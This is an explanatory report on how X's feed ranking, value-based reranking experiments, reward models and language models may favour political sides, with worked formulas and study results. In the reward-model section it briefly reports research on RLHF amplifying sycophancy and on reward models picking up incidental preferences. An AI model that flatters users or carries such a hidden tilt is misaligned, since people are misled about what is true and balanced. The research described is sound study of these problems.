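X's notes in May listed 15 predicted actions, while *x-algo*, a walkthrough of the same release, counted 19. None of them records whether a post was true or worth the user's time. The closest to a stated preference is "not interested", which has a weight of about −43. Someone has to decide which actions the company will treat as evidence of what people want, and the model can't make up for a missing one.

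The rule for repeated authors could affect the parties unequally. Its reported settings fit this formula, where n is 1 for an author's first post, 2 for the second and so on:

Share of score kept = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

Under this rule, four posts that would each score 1 alone have a combined score of 2.41 instead of 4. If one party's politicians post four times as often as the other's, the rule reduces the advantage they get from posting more.

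Filters limit an author's reach among new readers more than among existing followers. X tunes some of its spam classifiers to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more harmless posts. It applies these classifiers only to posts by authors the user doesn't follow. If a classifier made more mistakes with one party's posts, that party's politicians would find it harder to reach new readers, and their existing followers would not notice.

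The code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which keeps certain posts out of recommendations. A comment above it quotes the electoral law it is meant to satisfy. Programmers wrote this political rule by hand, but it came from legislators, so it is not evidence of the programmers' own views.

Decisions about training data are harder to see. Someone has to choose how many months of records to use and whether very active users count more than less active ones. Each choice could change what Phoenix learns about either party without changing any of the weights.

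Several options in the code are switched off, including one that would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new users. This would limit their feeds almost entirely to accounts they follow. Ranking seems to have led some participants in the 2023 experiment to follow conservative accounts by showing them strangers' posts, and turning the option on would largely prevent this for new users. Staff could presumably turn it off again just as easily, but people would still be following the accounts they had added in the meantime.

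### The missing mutual follows

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" that would show people more posts from mutual follows (people who follow each other). Bier said staff had noticed that data on these relationships "was missing from the algo", so friends appeared less often in people's replies. The reply section, he said, had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

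This is a little puzzling, because X wrote in its notes from May that the software had begun to fetch "mutual follow graphs" and "mutual follow scores". Perhaps the ranking did not make proper use of the data until two months later. In any case, a model trained on users' histories had not learned to give friends the prominence that X wanted. X responded with the bonus of 15, a rule of thumb written by people, although it had said that it had removed most such rules from the system.

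According to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*, X began testing the change on a Friday and launched it late the following Monday. Bier reported that replies rose by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. Later that week he said that users were "sending double our average of original posts & replies".

The two claims could both be true. A small test can understate the effect of a full launch because a user who replies to a friend may get no answer when the friend's feed hasn't changed. But the later claim has no comparison group, and cryptocurrency enthusiasts spent that week posting about the return of their old feeds. The test figures are probably the better guide to the immediate effect, although they cover only one long weekend and come only from X.

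None of the three is a measure of anger or politics. Bier credited a fifteenfold boost with the steep fall in ragebait, but the boost in the August code is only fourfold, because it adds 15 to a weight of 5. X may have changed the number between his statement and the August code, or Bier may have described an addition as a multiplication. Engadget's reporter disputed the fall, writing "My feed suggests otherwise", though one person's feed is weak evidence.

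The change could still matter for politics. For example, a stranger's provocative post might have a 5% chance of a reply, with the same chances of a like and a report as in the earlier example, while a friend's post has a 1% chance of a reply.

| Post | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 0.0516 | 0.2016 |
| Stranger's provocative post | 0.1887 | 0.1887 |

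The bonus lifts the friend's post from far below the stranger's to just above it. If the user mostly replies to strangers to argue with political opponents, the feed will now show fewer of those opponents, even though the rule concerns only friendship. The party whose posts had spread most through hostile replies would lose the most reach. In 2021 the NYU researchers suspected this party was the Republicans, but no one has published figures on which party lost reach in July 2026.

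X's staff had not noticed that friends were disappearing from replies, but they were able to change this within days of testing a fix. Bier's role seems to have been limited before then. According to Protos, he said that he had given feedback on the algorithm but made no significant changes to it since joining X, and that xAI was mostly responsible for it.

### How a ranking learns from its own results

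A ranking influences what people click on, and their clicks influence later rankings. On X, a reply enters the user's history, which Phoenix uses for its next predictions. The reply can later also become part of the data on which X trains the model for everyone. Epstein and colleagues described how angry replies could sustain such a feedback loop, but they did not test this experimentally.

A group in Barcelona did test a feedback loop, using a much simpler ranking. Their October 2025 paper later appeared as *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how 432 Americans responded to lists in random order. Each list had ten stories about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Participants clicked on one story, then said whether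 they would like or share it.

Other things being equal, people were about 9% more likely to click an item than the one just below it. Over nine steps this compounds, making them about 2.2 times as likely to click the top story as the tenth. People also preferred stories from their own side. Among those with strong views, 50% on the left and 47% on the right liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

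The researchers then recruited 1,534 people and let each person's choices change the list for the next. A click raised a story's popularity according to this rule:

Increase for the user's own group = 1 + η if the user liked or shared the story, otherwise 1

Increase for the other groups = (1 − λ) × the increase for the user's own group

Here η is the reward for a like or share, and λ is the degree of personalisation. Some participants saw lists with both settings at zero, so only clicks counted and everyone had the same ranking. Others saw lists with η at 100 and λ at 1, so a like or share added 100 points and each group (left, centre and right) had its own ranking.

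In an invented example, 100 people on the far left and 100 on the moderate left each click on one story. If only clicks count, each group contributes 100 points. Now suppose that 50 of the far-left group and 35 of the moderate group also like or share their story. At the higher setting, where a like or share adds 100 points to the click's 1, the far left contributes 50 × 101 + 50 = 5,100 points and the moderate left 35 × 101 + 65 = 3,600. The far left then has about 42% more influence over a ranking that both groups see, even though everyone clicked once. Stories that rise in the ranking also attract more clicks, including from people with milder views, because they are placed higher.

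As D'Ignazi and colleagues expected, left-leaning and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20% more on extreme stories from their own side. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%. People in the centre hardly changed their choices.

The experiment tested the two settings only in combination. In the group's simulations, personalisation had a stronger effect than the reward for liking and sharing. The researchers did only three separate runs for each topic and setting, too few for a statistical test that treats each run as one observation. The results did hold when they grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

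The experiment also differs from X, which predicts each person's actions instead of adding up popularity in three groups. Its reward of 100 is much more extreme than X's tenfold difference between a reply and a like. These differences make the experiment a poor way to estimate how strong the loop is on X, though it is still good evidence that the loop can occur.

The click-only ranking put centrist stories highest, at an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while moderate-left stories averaged 4.7 and moderate-right ones 6.7. The researchers had recruited a sample balanced by party, but participants in the first experiment leaned slightly left on the issues. If the second group did too, a ranking that only counted clicks would have favoured left-leaning news. On a platform with more active users on the right, the same software could favour right-leaning news.

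Feedback loops also make it harder to undo an earlier choice. X's bonus for friends affects scores immediately, but records from the months before July may show users replying mainly to strangers. A model trained on those records could keep predicting such replies until enough new data replaces the old.

### What outsiders still can't check

In January, X (2026) described the Phoenix files as "example code". Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes researchers who disagreed, saying the published parts would not help anyone understand how X works. The August release addressed some of this criticism. It included the weights needed for the calculations above and, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, made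 the published code 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves.

The largest gap in what X has released is the live model. The anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026) lists the model's trained numbers and X's method for building each user's history of actions among the things X has kept back. Outsiders also lack the training data. They can calculate a score once they have the probabilities, but they can't find out which probabilities the live model gives to otherwise similar posts by a Democrat and a Republican. A learned political tilt would appear as a difference between those probabilities. Researchers can test the small version of Phoenix, but a larger model trained on different records might behave differently.

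Some filters are just as hard to check. X has withheld the prompts for Grox, its system for classifying the content of posts, and has replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. Without the real numbers, outsiders can't tell which mistakes X chose to accept or whether they affect the parties equally. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that X runs the same code and settings.

X now lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file that lists any labels it has applied to their account or posts. The company says it wants to let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", as quoted by Social Media Today. Researchers could collect these files from Democrats and Republicans who post similar material and compare how often X labels them. They would need to recruit participants carefully, since people who already suspect censorship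 would be more likely to volunteer. Equal rates would not rule out a difference in reach, because a post can also lose reach when Phoenix predicts that few people will reply to it, which the labels don't show.

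## Experiments that rank by political values on purpose

Outsiders can't tell whether X's trained model has learned to favour a party. In some experiments, though, researchers know what the ranking is meant to favour because they specify a value themselves, then rank people's real feeds by it and measure the effects. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study of 715 X users, co-wrote the papers on all the main experiments of this kind described here, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

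### From a definition to a ranking

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for building societal values into a ranking system. Researchers pick a concept that social scientists already know how to measure and turn its definition into instructions for a language model. They check the model's scores against those of human raters, then add the scores to the ranking. Finally, they run an experiment on users to test whether the new ranking has the intended effect.

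Under one set of instructions, the model rates a post's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. It checks for support for violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets 1, a post with name-calling or emotion but no support for violence gets 2, and a post with all three gets 3.

Under these rules, a calm post that supports violence without insulting anyone fits none of the ratings, so the model has to pick one without guidance. An insulting post that doesn't support violence still gets a 2 for supporting it. But anyone who reads the instructions can spot these faults and suggest a better rule, which is impossible with a preference hidden in a trained model's weights.

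Checking the scores against human raters shows whether the model applies the definition roughly as people do. It can't show that the definition is good or reveal a political leaning that the model shares with the raters.

Adding the scores to a feed takes one more term in the formula:

New score = engagement score − h × hostility score

In the invented example with a reply weight of 10, the partisan attack scored 0.44 and the local news 0.20. If the model gives the attack a hostility score of 5 and the local news 0, the attack ranks below the local news once h exceeds 0.24 ÷ 5 = 0.048. Someone has to choose h, as with the reply weight.

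### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether reranking a social media feed can change affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. They ran the experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, on X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

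Their definition of hostility had eight parts, taken from an earlier study of threats to democracy: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance from the other side, and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the software treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

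The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024) describes an experiment completed by 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed and could reorder it in about three seconds, before they saw it.

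The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added hostile posts that matched their politics for others. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full supply of posts. Each treatment had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's order. The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, both in the feed and on the day after the experiment.

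| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 points | −2.56 points |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

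Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the ranking changed their feelings. The size of the change is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for the day after run from 0.15 to 4.06 points for showing fewer hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 for showing more, so either effect could be tiny. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, but nobody knows whether the effect of one week's ranking would last a month.

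Feelings of calm and excitement did not change detectably, and the differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts.

Such a ranking might still hurt a company's business. When the software moved hostile posts down, people reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. When it moved them up, people reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if real, they would matter a great deal to a company that depends on reposts.

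The study also detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans, but only 425 participants were Republicans, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect an overall shift of about two points. They could easily have missed a smaller gap between the parties. The finding also covers only the effect on readers, not on authors. If one party's politicians wrote twice as many hostile posts as the other's, they would lose more reach, even if supporters of both parties warmed to each other equally.

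Chenyan Jia, one of the authors, says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team demoted posts instead of removing them because of possible "censorship concerns". Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling, but they saw 91% fewer of them, so the difference between demotion and removal might matter little to someone whose post was demoted.

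### Why the size is harder to set than the direction

Feelings moved in the direction the researchers chose both times. More surprisingly, the two measured effects were nearly equal, even though the cut in exposure to hostile posts was about four times as large as the increase. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6%, or 17, were hostile. Cutting exposure by 91% removed roughly 15 of these, while raising it by 23% added about four.

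One possible reason is that the added posts all agreed with the user's politics, so they probably attacked the other party, whereas the demoted posts included attacks on the user's own side. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the true effects might still differ by a factor of four. Either way, an engineer who knew only the result of the cut could not have confidently predicted the result of the increase.

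How engineers apply a value also matters. An earlier experiment by Jia and other colleagues, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), used a fixed feed instead of people's own. Moving antidemocratic posts down reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement-ranked feed, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Putting warnings on them backfired among conservatives. Every version applied the same value, so no one could have predicted from the designers' goals alone which would fail.

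None of these feeds differed measurably from a chronological one in its effect on animosity. This doesn't prove that the feeds were equally good, but perhaps most of the benefit came from undoing the effects of engagement ranking. If so, a platform could get that benefit without defining "antidemocratic". Anyone who proposes ranking by a stated value should compare it with chronological ranking as well as engagement ranking.

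### Ranking by 19 basic values

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues left the choice of value to users. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, they used Schwartz's 19 basic values, as the study of 715 X users had done. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software added up the products:

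Score = w(tradition) × tradition + w(equality) × equality + … and so on for all 19 values

Suppose a post about restoring a village church scores 5 for tradition and 0 for equality, and an appeal for refugees scores 1 for tradition and 5 for equality. If someone gives tradition a weight of 1 and equality a weight of 0.25, the posts' weighted totals are 5 and 2.25, so the church post ranks first. Swapping the weights changes the totals to 1.25 and 5.25, which puts the appeal first.

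The scale doesn't distinguish opposing a value from not mentioning it, which matters for politics. A post that mocks tradition scores 0 for tradition, the same as a post about a cat. Raising the weight on tradition therefore lifts posts that praise it, but doesn't rank posts that mock it below unrelated ones.

To check the scores, the researchers used 4,562 posts that at least four people had each rated. On a scale of 0 to 6, GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the raters' average, while a single rater was typically 1.07 points from the average of the others. The model therefore did slightly better than a typical person, but an error this large also reflects how much people disagree about which values a post expresses.

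Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether users could recognise a feed ranked this way. They showed 141 people two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. People chose correctly 76.1% of the time. They did well on caring (89.7%) and tradition (82.4%), but no better than guessing on avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

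In a further experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. These figures look better than they are because a person who can't tell the difference still guesses right half the time. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, the share who recognised it would be:

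Share who recognised the feed = 2 × share correct − 1

That gives 52% for the 141 people in the first experiment, 45% for those who changed one slider and 23% for those who changed several. A feed can follow a user's settings exactly without the user being able to tell, so it is hard for users to notice when it stops.

The new order had little to do with X's. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau:

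τ = (pairs of posts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their ranking and X's was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from a shuffled feed. Individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so a few people chose settings that came fairly close to X's order.

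Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation shows how much the feeds differed but not which one people would rather use, so it supports only a weaker claim. Each person tried the sliders in a single session, and what people say they want can differ from what they respond to. The software also could reorder only about 200 posts at a time, all of which X's engagement ranking had already selected.

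### Do engagement feeds already have values?

Supporters of explicit values say that a feed without them is still not neutral. Bernstein and colleagues argue that any ranking formula contains some idea of what good content is, and that engagement ranking mostly serves individual enjoyment, stimulation and freedom of choice. If a feed serves some values anyway, it seems more honest to state them where people can object.

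Supporters are right that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but it is less clear which values it favours. In the sliders study, pleasure and novelty were the values that appeared most strongly in participants' X feeds, and values with a personal focus appeared more strongly than those with a social focus. This seems to support the view that engagement ranking favours enjoyment, but the study measured what the feeds contained, not what the ranking added, and people may simply post a lot about having fun. The study of 715 X users measured what the ranking raised. Stanford HAI reports that the ranking tended to raise posts at odds with users' own values, which is not the same as favouring enjoyment.

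Bernstein and colleagues also write that feed algorithms "reflect and promote the values of their developers". Twitter's rightward tilt in 2020 is evidence against this claim for partisan values, but the claim is more plausible for values that engineers of both parties share.

### Who decides what "antidemocratic" means

The main objection to explicit values is that somebody has to define them. Bernstein and colleagues, who developed the method, are among those who raise this objection, and they ask whether a single chief executive should decide which values a platform favours. They also point out that demoting sources of misinformation could help democracy, but could also harm it because some of the public trusts those sources and wants to read them.

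Critics can dispute several parts of the eight-part definition. The model can't detect support for an undemocratic candidate without a criterion for which candidates are undemocratic. A call to bar someone from the ballot could be an attack on democracy or a defence of it, depending on what the candidate has done. A politician may oppose bipartisanship simply because they think the other party's bill is bad. Detecting a biased evaluation of politicised facts also requires a standard for what is true when the parties disagree about those facts.

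Requiring four of the eight features reduces the danger, because no single disputed label is enough to demote a post. But a post that openly supports violence can keep its place if it shows only two of the other features. Lowering the threshold to three would demote that post, along with many milder ones. As with the abuse filter, the right number depends on whether missing the worst posts or demoting mild ones seems worse.

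Dropping the most disputed features to get a definition everyone accepts might leave out some of the posts that matter most. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three features predicted colder feelings towards the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. Two of these are among the easiest to dispute. The analysis can't show that each one caused the colder feelings.

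Critics can reasonably say that the label "antidemocratic" makes a contested political judgement look like a technical one. But they can't infer from this that the ranking had no effect on hostility, because the researchers measured feelings towards the other party separately. A platform could describe the same ranking as reducing posts likely to make people dislike the other side. That description is easier to test, though people who think the other side deserves dislike would still object to it.

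### Letting users choose from 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Alexandria*, note that earlier projects ranked by single values that researchers or platforms had picked without asking users. To let each user decide, they built a library of 78 values and a browser extension that lets people raise or lower any of them in their own X feed.

The researchers collected 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and studies of what people value on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. Two of them removed values that software can't identify in a single post, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of at least 0.6), keeping whichever came first.

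Kolluri and colleagues compared the language model's labels for 12 values with the judgments of five human raters for each post. The model agreed with the raters on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, with agreement on individual values ranging from 68.8% to 100%. In interviews, 12 users said the full library made it easier to find values that suited them than a single list did. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library could express what they wanted more precisely.

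The library gives users far more choice, but other people still decide which values it includes. Merging two values because they often appear together could remove a distinction that some users care about. The restriction to single posts matters more politically because it excludes diversity of content, which no post can have by itself. A user can ask for more tolerance or less hostility, but not for a feed that represents both parties fairly. X's own model has the same limitation.

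User choice also can't resolve disagreements about how a feed affects other people. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party could choose to see more of them, and the experiment on X suggests that this person would come to dislike that party more. Whether a platform should allow this also concerns the other people who have to live with the result.

A milder worry is that people will choose to see only values they already hold. Ziv Epstein, who helped develop the sliders, told 404 Media that feeds that show people only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people want variety. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can suppress a value, relative to what other users see, or adding posts that appeal to people with opposing values. Both ideas could help, but someone at the platform would have to set the limit or decide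 how many of those posts to add.

Many people will never use the sliders. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had kept the default feed, although they could have left it just by changing a setting. A platform that offered all 78 values would still have to choose a ranking for everyone who didn't set their own.

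## Reward models and language models used as judges

In those experiments, language models decided which posts counted as hostile or traditional. Developers usually train such models with the help of another ranking system, a reward model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers. A political lean in the reward model can pass into the chatbot, and from there into any feed the chatbot helps to sort.

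### How comparisons become scores

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between the scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, because 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Each time someone picks B, training narrows the gap a little. After enough comparisons, the gap reflects how often people chose A. If 60% of them did, the gap that fits best is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls a systematic tilt in such scores "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the whole procedure.)

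Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before. The ideal result, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give in a more general form, is:

New odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (r_A − r_B))

Here β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training. With β at 1, it now gives A 60% of the time, matching the labellers' preference. With β at 5, the odds of A rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the labellers' 60% majority leads the chatbot to give A 88% of the time.

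### Where political values can enter

Deliberate political choices are easiest to find in written guidelines. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company has used since early 2024 to train its chatbot, Claude. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. People at Anthropic chose this wording to affect how Claude talks about politics.

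The choice of labellers matters even if the guidelines never mention politics. Suppose left-leaning labellers prefer answer A 80% of the time and right-leaning ones 20%. An evenly divided group would split 50–50, but a group in which two-thirds lean left would prefer A 60% of the time. A company could end up with such a group simply by hiring where labour is cheap or where graduates live.

A reward model can also learn preferences from labellers' judgements that the labellers would not endorse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models often rely on incidental patterns in human comparisons more heavily than people do. If labellers slightly prefer a certain style, and one side's arguments more often come in that style, the model could favour that side even though no labeller meant to.

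The last entry point for political values is *pretraining*, which happens before the others. Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including plenty about politics.

### A left lean from training on facts

Earlier research had found that language models moved left politically after developers trained them on human preferences. But labellers judge helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so nobody could tell which was responsible. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tried to isolate the effect of truthfulness.

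A test of political lean in reward models used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, in a similar style and length. For example, a pair might argue for and against a higher minimum wage. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

The researchers began with three publicly available reward models that other groups had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left. The larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in their training data.

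They then trained their own reward models from Pythia, a family of language models whose pretraining text is public. They used three model sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and four sets of true and false statements: tricky general questions, claims about people and things in Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model gave left-leaning statements higher average scores, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. All three sizes are small by today's standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

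Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the factual datasets contained political material. They found such material in only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even though they had removed that material before training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to score both lower. A crude model that looked only at short runs of words showed a similar lean on the simple facts, but not on the other three datasets. Fulay and colleagues had not expected the lean and left its cause open.

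The statements used in the test could also explain the left lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written better arguments for the left, and the researchers warn that generated statements can carry such biases. Or the right-leaning statements may have contained more errors, in which case a truthful model should score them lower. The results by topic don't fit this second explanation well. If accuracy were the reason, the left lean of the models trained on facts should stand out on climate change, but it hardly did. Their strongest left lean was on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and on taxation they preferred the right-leaning statements.

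### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues studied where a reward model's values come from. They compared ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave the models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. One developer had trained both a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same human comparisons. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

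Across 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models preferred words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones preferred words about relationships, such as "family". The researchers then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 human comparisons to mostly close the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

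This makes pretraining a plausible source of the lean that Fulay and colleagues found. However, achievement and relationships are not party positions, and one-word answers are a narrow test. The finding also complicates the idea that engineers pass on their own values. A company that picks Gemma over Llama for its speed also picks a set of values that its engineers may never have examined.

### Do language models share their creators' ideology?

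Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 language models from several countries. They asked each model to describe a political figure, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model what it had written and asked how the writer probably felt about that person, from very negative to very positive. They repeated this for 3,991 people, in each of the six official UN languages the model supported, and averaged the ratings for people who shared a political tag, such as support for the European Union.

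This method is closer to normal use than giving a chatbot a political questionnaire, but each model rates its own output. A model that treats praise of a politician as fact might label its own flattering description neutral.

The regional differences were large. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to central planning, and Alibaba's to sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

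The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini. This is some evidence against the idea that models reflect their owners' politics, although Grok's position does fit Elon Musk's. All of these models are from 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) repeats the claim in the title of the study by Buyl and colleagues. Their discussion is more careful, and says they did not aim to identify causes. A Chinese company differs from an American one in its staff, training text, labellers, customers and the laws it has to obey. Buyl and colleagues argue that the text available in each language can't be the whole explanation, because the maker's region mattered as well as the language of the question. That is reasonable, but a model trained mostly on Chinese text could carry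 Chinese assumptions into its English answers. Replacing the builders while keeping the training text fixed would separate their effects, but nobody outside the companies can do that.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a partial substitute. They compared two versions of seven models, using only models for which the developer had published both the version pretrained on text and the finished chatbot. Both versions share that pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what the developer did afterwards. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably.

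After this later training, the three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The change was large in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the early version was neutral about China and the chatbot favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. The other Chinese chatbots ended up close to neutral or slightly against China, even those that had moved towards it.

Six out of seven is suggestive, but chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. A test that also counted the size of the shifts gave stronger support (p = 0.032), with Qwen contributing much of the total. The title also claims too much. Later training uses data too, including labellers' comparisons, and a company may have to train a model to favour its government. Bladon and Bent also can't rule out that the early versions had leanings that their questions didn't reveal.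 A model can inherit some values from its initial training text and acquire others later, so their results are compatible with those of Christian and colleagues.

### When a language model reorders recommendations

Some platforms could soon ask a language model to do the ranking directly. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this on YouTube's recommendations. They used the viewing histories of 97 Americans, divided into 9,848 overlapping sessions. For each session, they gave a language model summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 that YouTube recommended next, and told it to rank the 30 by how well they suited the viewer. They did not ask it to consider politics.

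They measured the chance that a politically congenial video (one from the viewer's own side) ranked above one that wasn't. For a list that runs congenial, other, congenial, other, the figure is 0.75, because the congenial video is higher in three of the four possible congenial-other pairs. A shuffled list gives 0.5 on average.

The main analysis covers right-leaning sessions because the data contained few left-leaning ones. YouTube's own order scored 0.50. The three language models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and were also better than YouTube at matching the topics viewers had been watching. All of them except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos higher.

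An older technique that only compares the wording of videos scored 0.69, so the effect wasn't unique to language models. People on the same side tend to talk about the same things in the same terms, so a system that looks for similar videos finds politically similar ones. To test whether the models also responded to political side itself, the researchers built artificial histories and lists on a single topic, and all the models still favoured the viewer's side.

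When the researchers added a few sentences telling the models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme material, the congenial score fell by 0.13 to 0.24, and extreme videos dropped below where YouTube had put them. The added instructions also erased most of the improvement in matching viewers' interests, though the lists still matched them about as well as YouTube's or slightly better. Because the study replayed old viewing histories, it can't show whether anyone would have watched the reordered videos or changed their mind.

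### How developers test for even-handedness

In late 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), two leading developers published tests of their own chatbots, and the tests measure different things.

Anthropic tested political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, the two requests in each pair written from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often the chatbot refused.

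| Chatbot | Even-handed | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to those two, because Anthropic tested them without the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before a conversation begins. It tested the Claude models with theirs, which included a direction to be even-handed, and acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

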